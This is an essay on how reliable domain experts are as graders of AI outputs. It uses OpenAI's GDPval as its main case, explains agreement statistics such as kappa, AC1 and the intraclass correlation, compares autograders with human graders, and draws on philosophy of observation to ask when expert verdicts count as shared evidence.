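# Domain experts as graders of AI outputs: reliability and shared evidence

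## What expert grading is and what would make a grade shared evidence

In expert grading, people with professional training in a field evaluate an AI system by judging its outputs. Developers use it where no answer key exists. A computer can check a sum or run a program against tests, but a care plan or legal memo can have flaws that only a professional in the field is likely to notice. The results then go to people who could not have graded the outputs themselves, such as managers choosing a model or officials deciding whether to regulate one. It is not obvious what these people can justifiably conclude from the grades.

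### GDPval, an evaluation built on expert grades

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, an evaluation named after gross domestic product. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), it was meant to track how well models do real work that has economic value.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within those sectors, they picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all, from software developers to film editors and real estate brokers. They then recruited people with at least four years in the occupation (the average was 14) to write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the document, spreadsheet, video or design the professional made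 in response. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. All 1,320 tasks went through at least three rounds of human review, and OpenAI published the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation.

OpenAI brought in more professionals from the same occupations to grade work on the 220 open tasks. A grader opened the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, some by models and some by human professionals, then ranked the deliverables and wrote a justification. One comparison took over an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each task and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Even without labels, a grader familiar with the models could have guessed which was which, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude frequently wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally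 gave its own name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables as good as or better than the professional's.

To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each grade as 1 if the grader preferred the model's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two grades is one minus the absolute difference between them, so matching grades score 1, a preference and a tie score 0.5, and opposite preferences score 0. Agreement averaged 71% across pairs of graders. Two graders who chose between the deliverables by tossing coins would average 50%, and the team reports no figure corrected for chance.

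A follow-up exercise makes the 71% more concrete. The team took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional and asked other experts in the occupation how serious the failure was. Most often they called the model's work acceptable but weaker. They called it bad or catastrophic in about 29% of ratings, and in 23% they disagreed with the original grader and judged the model's version better.

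OpenAI also trained an autograder, a language model that grades outputs in place of a person. It agreed with the human graders 66% of the time, five percentage points less than they agreed with one another. It did worse on the output of strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier findings that language models tend to favour their own responses (the autograder is based on GPT-5). It could not grade 12 of the 220 tasks because of technical limits, such as having no internet access and being able to run only Python. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the autograder as a cheap substitute but still recommend human experts.

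GDPval scores soon appeared in claims about how models compare with people. In December 2025 OpenAI reported a score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, against 38.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, and described the newer model as the first to perform at or above human expert level on well-specified tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, republishes results from the public GDPval leaderboard. OpenAI has since moved to a new version. It reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes noted in October 2026, and in November *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced that OpenAI's latest model had gained 6.2 points over GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2. The new version draws on longer projects in fields like consulting, finance and design. It is internal to OpenAI, whereas readers of the 2025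 results could at least open 220 of the tasks and see what the graders had been looking at.

### Verdicts, rubrics, reliability and validity

A *verdict* is a grader's judgement of an output. In GDPval a verdict is a preference or a tie; in other evaluations it may be a score out of ten or a pass. A *rubric* is a written list of criteria, often with weights, that a grader applies to an output. GDPval's human graders answered one broad question, which deliverable better fulfilled the request, and often weighed structure, style and aesthetics along with correctness. The autograder used a rubric as well as the files, as Patwardhan and colleagues explain in the 2026 conference version of their paper.

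*Reliability* is how consistent verdicts are when the same people, or others, grade the same outputs again. The 71% measures reliability. *Validity* is how well verdicts measure what the evaluation is supposed to measure, and high reliability does not guarantee it.

Suppose two pharmacists grade ten model answers about the highest safe daily dose of a drug. Both trained with a handbook that puts the limit at 4 grams, but later trials have lowered it to 3. Six of the answers give 3 grams and four give 4. Each pharmacist fails the six and passes the four, then gives the same grades when asked again a month later. All ten grades are wrong, even though the pharmacists agree perfectly with each other and with their own earlier grades.

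Imperfect agreement limits validity only loosely. If every GDPval comparison has a correct verdict, we can score each grader's closeness to it on the scale used for agreement. When two graders return opposite verdicts, their closeness to the correct one averages one half, whatever the correct one is. When they return the same verdict, both may be right or both wrong. An average agreement of 71% is therefore compatible with average correctness anywhere between about 15% and about 85%. Nobody believes that experienced professionals are near the bottom of that range, but the reason for ruling it out has to come from evidence other than the agreement figure.

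It can also be unclear what a valid verdict would be. GPT-5 lost to the professionals mainly through formatting errors, and prompting it to check its work, especially the layout, raised its win rate by five percentage points. A consultant whose clients judge a firm by its slides could reasonably say the model became five points better at professional work, but an economist who wants to know whether the analysis behind the slides holds up might well disagree. The graders could agree with one another perfectly in either case.

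### Three readings of "shared"

A reader who doubts a GDPval result can download the open tasks, but repeating the grading is much harder. Each of the 1,980 comparisons takes more than an hour, so grading one model would take one person about a working year. That person would also need to be competent in 44 occupations, and most readers could not grade the work of even one. They need some other reason to rely on the result.

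The question is an instance of an older one about evidence in general. In the entry "Evidence" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kelly writes that people commonly expect evidence to serve as a neutral arbiter between parties who hold rival theories. Evidence can settle such a dispute only if all the parties have access to it, so many philosophers and scientists have demanded that it be public. In the seventeenth century, Robert Boyle, one of the founders of the Royal Society, insisted that witnessing an experiment be a collective act. In 1952, Carl Hempel wrote that empirical science requires evidence that "can be secured by different observers and does not depend essentially on the observer."

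How much Hempel's requirement rules out depends on who the observers are. If they include everybody, evidence is shared only when anyone can repeat the check. Some philosophers of Hempel's generation leaned this way. Rudolf Carnap wanted observation reports to use words such as "blue" and "hard", which any speaker of the language can apply. Parts of a GDPval verdict would meet this standard. Promised files were often missing from Gemini's and Grok's responses, and over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. Anyone can confirm either fault without 14 years in an occupation. But a layperson can't confirm a verdict that a legal memo has missed the risk that matters most to the client in the same way, and OpenAI hired lawyers to make that kind of judgement.

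Under a looser standard, evidence is shared when any qualified person would reach the same verdict. Piccinini (2010) defends roughly this standard in *Scientific Methods Must Be Public, and Descriptive Experience Sampling Qualifies*. Piccinini defines a method as public if different investigators can apply it to the same questions and get the same data when they do. Nobody has to carry out the repetition, so an astronomer who alone saw an event in the sky still has public data, because other skilled observers in the same place would have recorded the same thing. People who claim to see coloured auras around other people's heads do not have public data, because most of those who follow the instructions see nothing and the believers cannot teach the method to unbiased people.

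Expert grading is much more like astronomy than aura reading, because any trained person can examine the deliverable. Still, GDPval's graders agreed only 71% of the time, so their method is only partly public if Piccinini's definition, which requires them to obtain the same data, is applied strictly. Deciding who counts as qualified is a deeper problem. If the only test is whether people with the same training reach the same verdict, the two pharmacists pass, but so, presumably, would a school of aura readers that gave diplomas to students who reported the right colours. Agreement among the qualified helps an outsider who already has some reason to think that the qualification goes with getting things right.

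That leads to a third reading, on which evidence is shared when outsiders have good reason to rely on a verdict they cannot repeat. *Science, Publicity, and Consciousness* (Goldman, 1997) goes furthest in removing obstacles to this reading. On the traditional view, scientific evidence can come only from methods that different investigators can use and that will produce agreement among them. Goldman rejects this constraint because cognitive scientists regularly rely on subjects' reports of their own experience, and no investigator can repeat those observations. Goldman also rejects the weaker requirement that someone must have publicly validated a method's reliability, even if not everyone can use the method.

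Kelly also gives the example of a headache. A person with a headache has grounds for believing in it that nobody else can have. Other people have to rely on different evidence, such as what the sufferer says or does. Similarly, a reader of GDPval never gets the evidence the lawyer noticed in the memo. The reader learns only that a lawyer with a certain background preferred one memo to another, and has to decide how much weight to give that preference as evidence.

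Such a reader will find Goldman's fallback harder to give up than the original constraint. Piccinini objects that, on Goldman's account, other people can reject a subject's report only if she contradicts herself. Applied to grading, that test would accept both pharmacists' grades. Relying on that test alone is harder to justify for graders than for people reporting headaches, because a second expert can open the same file and, for some tasks, later events will show who was right.

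Another of Kelly's examples shows what the outsider lacks. Koplik spots are a reliable sign of measles, and were so before any doctor discovered the connection. But a person who sees the spots on a patient and has never heard of the connection has no reason to believe that the patient has measles. Kelly calls a reliable sign indicator evidence, and calls evidence that makes a belief reasonable normative evidence. An expert's verdict may be an excellent indicator of quality and still give an outsider no reason to believe it, if the outsider has no grounds for thinking that this expert's verdicts track quality. In the measles case, someone can simply tell the person about the connection, which is settled medical knowledge, but whether an expert grader's verdicts track quality is often in dispute.

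*Shared evidence*, then, is evidence that people other than its producer have good reason to use, including people who could not have produced it. This definition follows the third reading. It leaves open whether the good reason must come from a check that anyone can repeat, from agreement among the qualified or from some other source. There are four competing views on this question. The first holds that an expert's verdict is a trained observation, which others may use much as they use an instrument reading, even when the expert's skill is tacit knowledge that nobody can fully put into words. The second holds that a grader can share only as much of a verdict as fits into criteria that other people can check. The third holds that graders must earn their standing by giving correct verdicts on test items whose answers someone has established independently. The fourth holds that outsiders can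 seldom check the criteria or the test results either, and so must decide which experts and institutions to trust.

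## How agreement between graders is measured and what it can show

Agreement figures matter for all four views because they are often the main information an evaluation reports about its graders. They are easy to misread, since the same set of verdicts can score 0.94 on one respected measure and slightly below zero on another, and neither number measures how often the graders were right.

### Four measures of agreement

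*Percent agreement* is the share of outputs on which two graders return the same verdict. For a larger panel, it is the average across all pairs of graders. It works with any set of categories, but chance agreement inflates it. If two graders each pass 90% of answers at random, without reading them, they will agree on about 82%, because they will both pass about 81% and both fail about 1%.

*Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for luck. Write A for the observed agreement and E for the agreement we would expect if each grader kept the same pass rate but graded independently of the other. Then

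κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

For pass/fail verdicts with pass rates p and q, the agreement expected by chance is E = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that. It suits two graders and unordered categories. Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger panels in 1971. Weighted kappa counts near misses as partial agreement, which matters on a five-point scale because a 4 is closer to a 5 than to a 1.

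*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead. It comes from content analysis, in which trained coders sort texts into categories. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff’s Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between verdicts drawn at random from the whole pool. In Krippendorff's smallest example, two observers each label ten items 0 or 1. They differ on four items, so Dₒ is 0.40. Their 20 labels include 14 zeros and 6 ones, and two labels drawn at random differ 44% of the time, so Dₑ is about 0.44. Alpha is 0.095, even though the observers agree on 60% of the items.

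Alpha can be used with any number of graders and with missing labels. It also works with any kind of scale, because the user chooses how to count the size of a disagreement, and this choice affects the result. In another of Krippendorff's examples, four observers use the values 1 to 5, and 7 of the 48 labels are missing. Alpha is 0.743 if all mismatches count equally, 0.815 if the values are ranks and 0.849 if they are points on an evenly spaced scale.

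The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is for numerical scores. It splits the variance in the scores into real differences between outputs, differences in how strict the graders are, and leftover error:

ICC = V(outputs) / (V(outputs) + V(graders) + V(error))

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) has several versions, and the one used here counts differences in strictness between graders as unreliability. If one grader gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, their scores correlate perfectly, but the ICC is 0.77. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an ICC of 0.269 for three psychiatrists who scored chatbot responses, so only about 27% of the variance in their scores reflected real differences between the responses.

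| Measure | Data it suits | Usual thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Any categories | None in general use |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders, categories | Landis and Koch: 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above 0.80 almost perfect |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of graders, any scale, missing verdicts | Krippendorff: 0.80 good, 0.67 the minimum for drawing conclusions |
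| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores | Cicchetti: below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |

The thresholds are conventions. Landis and Koch acknowledged that theirs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still recommended them as a useful guide. The three scales also differ, so a value of 0.65 is "substantial" to Landis and Koch and "good" to Cicchetti, but too low for Krippendorff to draw conclusions from. None of the scales accounts for how the verdicts will be used, and a panel reliable enough to rank two chatbots may be nowhere near reliable enough to clear one for use with suicidal patients.

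### Pass rates and the dispute over kappa

Suppose two doctors each pass 77% of a model's answers and agree on 77.5% of them. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports overall figures close to these for HealthBench, a large set of health conversations with physicians' grades. By chance alone, the doctors would both pass an answer 59.3% of the time (0.77 × 0.77) and both fail it 5.3% of the time (0.23 × 0.23), so E is 64.6%. Kappa is then (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or about 0.36. If each doctor had passed half the answers and they had still agreed on 77.5%, E would be 50% and kappa would be 0.55.

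Counting the failures helps explain why the same rate of agreement gets such different scores. Out of 100 answers, the doctors with 77% pass rates each fail 23, and about 12 of those are the same answers. When one doctor fails an answer, the chance that the other also fails it is only about 51%. With pass rates of 50% and the same rate of agreement, that chance would be 77.5%. At the 77% pass rate, most of the agreement comes from answers that both doctors passed.

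Kilem Gwet, a statistician, argues that kappa becomes misleading when nearly all verdicts are the same. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) gives an example in which two raters judge whether each of 125 people has a trait. Both say yes for 118 people, only the first says yes for 5, only the second says yes for 2, and they never both say no. They agree on 94.4% of the people, yet kappa is −0.02 and Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet finds this absurd, since anyone looking at the counts would expect high reliability.

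Gwet traces the problem to how kappa accounts for luck. Cohen's E is the agreement we would see if every verdict were a guess. Gwet supposes instead that a grader knows the right verdict for some outputs and guesses on the rest. Lucky agreement can then occur only where at least one grader guesses, and there the graders agree half the time. Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates the share of outputs with guessing as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average pass rate. That share is 1 when graders pass half the outputs and close to 0 when they pass nearly all. Half of it, 2p(1 − p), is the expected lucky agreement, and using this in place of E in the formula for kappa gives Gwet's AC1. AC1 is 0.65 for the two doctors, compared with a kappa of 0.36, and 0.94 for the 125 people.

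Vach and Gerke (2023) make the main case against AC1 in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*. They point out that AC1's estimate of chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent graders with the same pass rate will *disagree*. AC1 therefore rises as pass rates become more lopsided, just when high agreement becomes easier to get by luck. In their most telling example, two raters each say yes 90% of the time and agree on 80% of cases. This is the lowest agreement possible, because each says no to 10% of cases and so they can disagree on at most 20%. Kappa is −0.11, but AC1 is 0.76. The two graders who pass nine answers in ten without reading them would get a slightly higher AC1, 0.78.

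Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa, that is, closer to the true reliability. Vach and Gerke reply that this result is to be expected, because Gwet defined the true value with the same guessing model that produced AC1. They also object to reading AC1 against Landis and Koch's bands, which were written for kappa, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* gives the same warning. In AC1's favor, *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many coefficients across a million two-by-two tables and rated AC1 well ahead of kappa. However, its benchmark was an index that ignores pass rates, so the comparison assumed that pass rates should not matter, which is the point in dispute.

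The agreement in Gwet's table of 125 people looks worse than Gwet acknowledges when the task is grading AI outputs. If the two raters were screening a model's answers and "no" meant dangerous, one would have flagged two answers and the other five, with no answer flagged by both. Somebody relying on them to catch dangerous answers would learn more from a score near zero than from 0.94.

Gwet's stronger point is that kappa can change even when the graders don't. If two graders are each right 90% of the time, on good and bad answers alike, and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of answers regardless of how many are good. But their kappa is 0.64 when half the answers are good and 0.25 when 95% are. Their AC1 also changes, from 0.64 to 0.76. When a model answers nearly everything well, a low kappa may therefore reflect the model's strength as much as any weakness in the graders.

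Kappa's defenders accept this and consider it appropriate. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes the statistician Helena Kraemer and colleagues, who held that high reliability is hard to achieve with any measure in a very homogeneous population. The ICC also falls when all the outputs are about equally good, because V(outputs) shrinks. *Estimating rater agreement in 2x2 tables* (1993) shows that kappa can be interpreted as an intraclass correlation. Both statistics describe how well particular graders can tell particular outputs apart, so a value obtained on one set of outputs may not hold for another.

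Researchers increasingly report several measures together. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which studies social media comments about AI harms, reports percent agreement, kappa and AC1. Its kappas fall as low as 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave the same verdict every time. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and kappa was reported as 0.00 for both. The zero for the second attribute can only be a convention, because when every score is identical, expected agreement (E) is 1 and the kappa formula divides zero by zero.

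Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, recommend choosing the main measure before seeing the results, then publishing it with the raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative measure. This is good advice for pass/fail verdicts because a reader who has the raw agreement and each grader's pass rate can quickly calculate kappa and AC1.

### What averaging several graders adds

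If single graders are unreliable, an evaluator can average several of them. The *Spearman–Brown formula* predicts the gain. If r is the reliability of one grader, the reliability of the mean of k graders is

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For the psychiatrists, r was 0.269, so the mean of all three scores has a reliability of (3 × 0.269) / (1 + 2 × 0.269), or about 0.52. The formula works because averaging preserves real differences between outputs while independent errors partly cancel. In one psychiatrist's scores, real differences make up 0.269 of the variance and everything else makes up 0.731. Averaging three psychiatrists' scores leaves the 0.269 unchanged and cuts the 0.731 to a third, or 0.244. Real differences then make up 0.269 / (0.269 + 0.244) of the variance in the mean, which matches the formula's 0.52.

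Further gains require many more graders. Reaching 0.80 would take 11 psychiatrists, and reaching 0.90 would take 25. With 11 graders instead of three, GDPval would need 7,260 comparisons per model rather than 1,980.

The average score from a very large panel can be almost perfectly reliable even when the individual raters are quite unreliable. *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) used 140 speech samples from language learners, each scored by 80 trained raters. For fluency, the reliability of a single rater was 0.371. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.98 for the average of 80 raters, which is what the study found.

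That 0.98 means a second panel of 80 similar raters would produce almost the same averages, including any mistake the whole pool of raters makes, such as treating speed as fluency.

Readers who only want to compare two models need less reliability than these figures suggest, because they can average over tasks as well as graders. A grader's random errors on single answers largely average out over hundreds of tasks. Strictness doesn't average out, but it cancels if the same graders judge both models equally strictly. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) relies on this for its model judge, which scores images a little lower than the average human does. The paper reports only differences between conditions on the same prompt, so a bias that affects all conditions equally cancels. A grader who is harsher on one model's style than on another's would still distort the comparison.

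### From agreement to accuracy

With one extra assumption, agreement does say something about how often graders are right. Suppose that graders choose between two verdicts, one of which is correct, that each grader picks the correct one with probability a, and that one grader's mistakes have no connection with another's. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

A = a² + (1 − a)²

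If we ignore ties, GDPval's 71% agreement fits graders who are each right about 82% of the time. It also fits graders who are each right about 18% of the time, because two graders who are usually wrong agree as often as two who are usually right. A majority vote of three graders with 82% accuracy would be right about 92% of the time, with all three right on 56% of outputs and exactly two right on another 36%. The majority vote of a large enough panel would almost never be wrong.

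Gwet derives a more general version of this equation for graders of unequal skill. It shows that 71% agreement doesn't determine either grader's accuracy, even if their errors are independent. For example, one grader could be right every time and the other 71% of the time.

The bigger problem is that experts' mistakes are probably not independent, because experts often find the same outputs hard. Suppose every grader knows the correct verdict on the same 42% of outputs and tosses a coin on the other 58%. Two graders then agree on 42% plus half of 58%, which is 71% again, but each is right only 71% of the time. A majority vote of three graders is also right only 71% of the time, because on the hard outputs it is right half the time.

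Graders can also share a bias. Suppose that on 70% of outputs each grader is right 82% of the time, as before, but on the other 30% an attractive layout hides a serious error and each grader is misled by it 82% of the time. Agreement is 71% on both kinds of output. Overall, a single grader is right 63% of the time, a majority of three is right 67% of the time, and no panel of any size will do better than 70%.

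| What produces 71% agreement | One grader right | Majority of three right | Very large panel right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 82% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| Same outputs hard for everyone | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Shared bias on 30% of outputs | 63% | 67% | 70% |

It is impossible to tell which of these is true from the verdicts of a three-person panel. On a two-way choice, three graders either all agree or split two to one, so average agreement of 71% means that they are unanimous on 56.5% of outputs in all three cases. Adding graders would make it possible to identify the coin tossers, whose votes on hard outputs would divide about evenly. It would not help detect the shared bias, because graders who are misled by the layout 82% of the time produce the same lopsided votes as graders who see through it 82% of the time. Telling these apart requires information about the correct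 verdicts from outside the panel.

Automated markers provide a real example of shared error. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tested models from several developers on student work from three British universities. At every university, every model marked the weakest assignments higher than the human markers did, and the strongest lower. Combining the models did not reliably improve accuracy, as expected when they all err in the same direction.

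Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) argue in *Beyond Agreement* that education research relies too heavily on agreement between raters to define ground truth, and should also consider the effects of annotations when people use them.

### Human agreement as a ceiling for autograders

Developers who replace experts with an autograder usually compare how often the autograder agrees with experts to how often experts agree with one another. They often treat the second rate as the upper limit for the first. An early example is *Rule Writing or Annotation*, in which seven people marked noun phrases in sentences. Their scores against an existing standard ranged from about 84 to 93, and the paper treats a person's score as an upper bound for any system trained on that person's work. *Can LLMs Grade Short-Answer Reading Comprehension Questions* (2023) makes the broader claim that agreement between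 raters "effectively sets a ceiling" on the accuracy to expect from a model. But it also reports that GPT-4 agreed with the ground truth more closely than expert raters agreed with each other when sorting answers into three classes.

The ceiling seems reasonable because, if experts are the only standard and they contradict one another, no autograder can agree with all of them. It would also be unfair to reject an autograder for disagreeing with a doctor only as often as a second doctor would. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) uses this comparison to defend its automatic grading of business cases. Automated and human scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of grading assignments, compared with 46.7% for pairs of human graders.

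Matching the agreement between human markers is a less demanding test when those markers agree less with each other. The study of undergraduate marking cites correlations between human markers from 0.47 to 0.93. The best model's correlation with the human marks at Cambridge was 0.67, which is within that range, but the range is wide enough to include markers whom most departments would want to retrain.

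An autograder can agree with human experts more often than they agree with each other. If GDPval's graders are each right 82% of the time and all errors are independent, a flawless autograder would match a human grader on 82% of outputs, compared with the 71% agreement between human graders. On the same assumptions, OpenAI's autograder, which matched the humans 66% of the time, would be right about 75% of the time. The five-point gap between its agreement with humans and their agreement with each other would then correspond to a gap of nearly eight points in accuracy.

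Studies often compare the autograder with the average of a panel, which makes high agreement easier to reach. In the speech study, the scores of two trained raters correlated at 0.39 on average, but a single rater's scores correlated with the average of all 80 raters at about 0.57 to 0.62, depending on the criterion. The second correlation is higher because averaging removes most of the noise in individual ratings. A machine that reaches 0.60 against that average is therefore about as good as a typical human rater, although it may appear much better if compared with the 0.39 figure.

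A fair test compares a model judge and a single human against the same kind of target. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* comes close to this with four people who labelled 168 images. The weighted kappa between its model judge and the majority verdict was 0.729, higher than for any pair of humans. Against individual humans, it was between 0.532 and 0.581, within the range that the humans achieved with each other. The judge's correlation with the average of all four people was 0.698, while each person's correlation with the average of the other three was between 0.587 and 0.657. The judge was slightly ahead, but it had the small advantage of being compared with an average of four people rather than three. The paper reasonably concludes that replacing the judge with a fifth human would not make the measurement more reliable.

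*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain by averaging alone. Two clinically trained annotators rated how far a chatbot endorsed a distressed user's view of events, and their weighted kappa was only 0.40. Two language models agreed with the pair's average at 0.63 and 0.65. Chi and colleagues warn that this does not mean the models outperformed the annotators, because averaging removes some of each person's idiosyncrasies. But if we treat the kappas as correlations, a third annotator of the same quality would agree with the average at only about 0.48. Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance, since the study had only 60 responses and the confidence interval for the 0.40 ran from 0.04 to 0.64. The models may also be more consistent than people. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) found a similar pattern with an automatic grader of programming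 notebooks, which agreed with each of two instructors (kappas of 0.87 and 0.84) more than they agreed with each other (0.77). The comparison covered only five students' work, and the paper does not claim that the system is superior.

A more consistent grader matches the average of the experts' grades better because it adds less noise, but that average includes the mistakes the experts share. In the layout example, an autograder that always gave the verdict most experts favour would be misled by every attractive layout and be right only 70% of the time, yet it would agree with each expert on 82% of outputs. A flawless autograder would agree with each expert on only 63%, below the 71% at which the experts agree with each other. A developer who compared the two autograders by their agreement with experts would therefore choose the less accurate one.

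## First view: an expert's verdict is a trained observation

A radiologist looks at a chest film and says there is a tumour in the left lung. According to the first view, this is a report of what is there, just as "it's raining" is. Surgeons and patients who could not have found the tumour themselves can act on the report without first getting a list of criteria from the radiologist. The view treats a doctor's judgment that a chatbot's answer is unsafe as the same kind of report. On this view, graders agree because the flaw is there and they have all learned to see it, an explanation that no agreement figure can supply.

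### What makes a report an observation

The philosopher W. V. Quine found the notion of observation too awkward to analyse, so he analysed a kind of sentence instead. An *observation sentence*, as Quine (1992) defines it in *Pursuit of Truth*, is true on some occasions and false on others, like "It's raining" or "That's a rabbit". Speakers accept or reject it outright, based on what is stimulating their senses at the time, without investigating further. All competent speakers who witness the occasion must also give the same verdict, which rules out reports of private feelings. Speakers do not have to explain how they can tell, just as most people can easily recognise a rabbit but would struggle to define one.

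Scientists rarely insist on sentences that everybody could judge. They stop looking for further evidence once witnesses who know the subject agree. For example, "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping" is observational enough for chemists. Quine therefore allows the definition to be relative to a community, so that a sentence is observational for a group if its members can agree on it outright when they witness the occasion. "There is a tumour" could then be an observation sentence for radiologists, though not for their patients.

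The first view depends on this relaxed version. But Quine thinks that if scientists perversely kept demanding more evidence, most of their reports would reduce to ones that any speaker with working senses could confirm, such as the position of a needle on a dial. He allows a few exceptions, such as reports of the indescribable smell of some uncommon gas. Someone who holds the first view about grading must think that many expert verdicts are also exceptions.

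Agreement alone does not make a report worth believing. In the 1956 essay *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind*, Wilfrid Sellars argues that the report "This is green" has authority because other people can infer from it that something green is present. A reader of expert grades likewise wants to infer from "the lawyer says this memo misses the main risk" that the memo misses it. But people can also infer the temperature from a thermometer, which knows nothing, so Sellars adds that the speaker must know such reports are reliable signs of green things.

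This seems to lead to a regress. To know that my reports of green are reliable, I must have observed that earlier ones were correct, and those observations would have required me to know already that my reports were reliable. Sellars replies that I only have to know now, from memory, that I made those earlier reports when green objects were present, even if I didn't know it at the time. A child can call things green for years before any of those utterances express knowledge, and a medical student can presumably do the same with shadows on a film.

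In *The Centrality of Sellars's Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Robert Brandom separates the two parts of the account by imagining a parrot that squawks "That's red" in front of exactly the things a human observer would call red. The parrot has the first ability an observer needs, a reliable disposition to respond differently to different stimuli. It lacks the second, the ability to treat its response as a claim that supports some claims, excludes others and may need defending. It does not take "red" to imply "coloured" or to rule out "green". We could still use the parrot as a measuring instrument, because *we* can draw the inferences. An autograder might understand no more than the parrot and be useful for the same reason.

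On this account, what people observe need not be simple or visible to everyone. A physicist can learn to look at tracks in a cloud chamber and report a particular subatomic particle without first describing the tracks and reasoning from them. If a colleague objects, the physicist can then describe the shape of the track and explain why that particle would leave it.

The philosophers' standard example of an expert who cannot give reasons for a verdict is the chicken sexer, who quickly sorts day-old chicks into males and females and supposedly cannot say how (though an experiment in the 1980s taught novices part of the skill with a short written instruction). A sexer who had no idea whether the sorting was accurate would fail Sellars's requirement, but a farmer who had seen the chicks grow up to match the sorting could still rely on it completely. The reader of an AI evaluation also relies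 on an expert's verdicts, but usually without having seen whether they turned out to be right.

### How training changes what people see

In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson argued that experts see things differently from other people, rather than seeing the same things and drawing faster conclusions. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler watching the same dawn. Tycho, who believed that the Earth stood still, sees the Sun climb, while Kepler sees the horizon roll away from a stationary Sun. Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where he wrote that a student looking at a bubble-chamber photograph sees broken lines, while a physicist sees a record of familiar events.

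Hanson's example is a problem for the first view, because Tycho was a superbly trained observer and was wrong about what was moving. If training shapes what experts see, a mistaken theory can shape it too. Hanson and Kuhn called observation "theory-laden", and *Observation and Growth in Scientific Knowledge* (1986) criticizes philosophers for expecting that one word to explain every connection between theory and observation. Quine's treatment is more precise. A chemist responds to a smell with the sentence "Hydrogen sulfide is escaping". The sentence as a whole is tied directly to that kind of stimulation, but one of its words, "hydrogen", also occurs throughout chemical theory. A chemist can therefore respond immediately even though the sentence has theoretical consequences, and can respond correctly while holding a false theory of gases.

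The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic description of how people learn to see this way. He had learned to read chest X-rays as a medical officer in the First World War, as Lysen (2023) recounts in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi describes a medical student watching a radiologist point out features of a patient's lungs on a screen. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and some spidery blotches between them, and suspects the experts of making things up. After a few weeks of listening and looking, the student begins to look past the ribs and see the lungs. Eventually the student sees scars, signs of infection and changes in the tissue, and understands the experts' remarks.

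The student could not have learned this skill from a lecture. Polanyi writes that an apprentice who watches a master "unconsciously picks up the rules of the art", including rules the master does not know (quoted in the Polanyi Society's *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology*). The sociologist Harry Collins has since divided such tacit knowledge into several kinds, some of which can be written down. *Phenomenological analysis of diagnostic radiology* argues that reading an image draws on an understanding of the imaging technology, of anatomy and of how diseases appear on film, as well as on remembered images.

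Polanyi describes what acquiring a trained eye feels like, but the student's growing confidence doesn't prove that the scars are there. Dudley Shapere's *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982) suggests where such proof might come from. Physicists say that they can observe the centre of the Sun, although nobody can see it. Light from the centre interacts with matter so often on its way out that it carries little trace of where it began. Neutrinos hardly interact with anything, so they come straight through, and a suitable detector on Earth can register a few of them. For Shapere, physicists observe something directly when a suitable receptor gets information from it without interference on the way. Whether that has happened depends on what physicists know about the source, the journey and the receptor, so they can observe more things as their knowledge grows.

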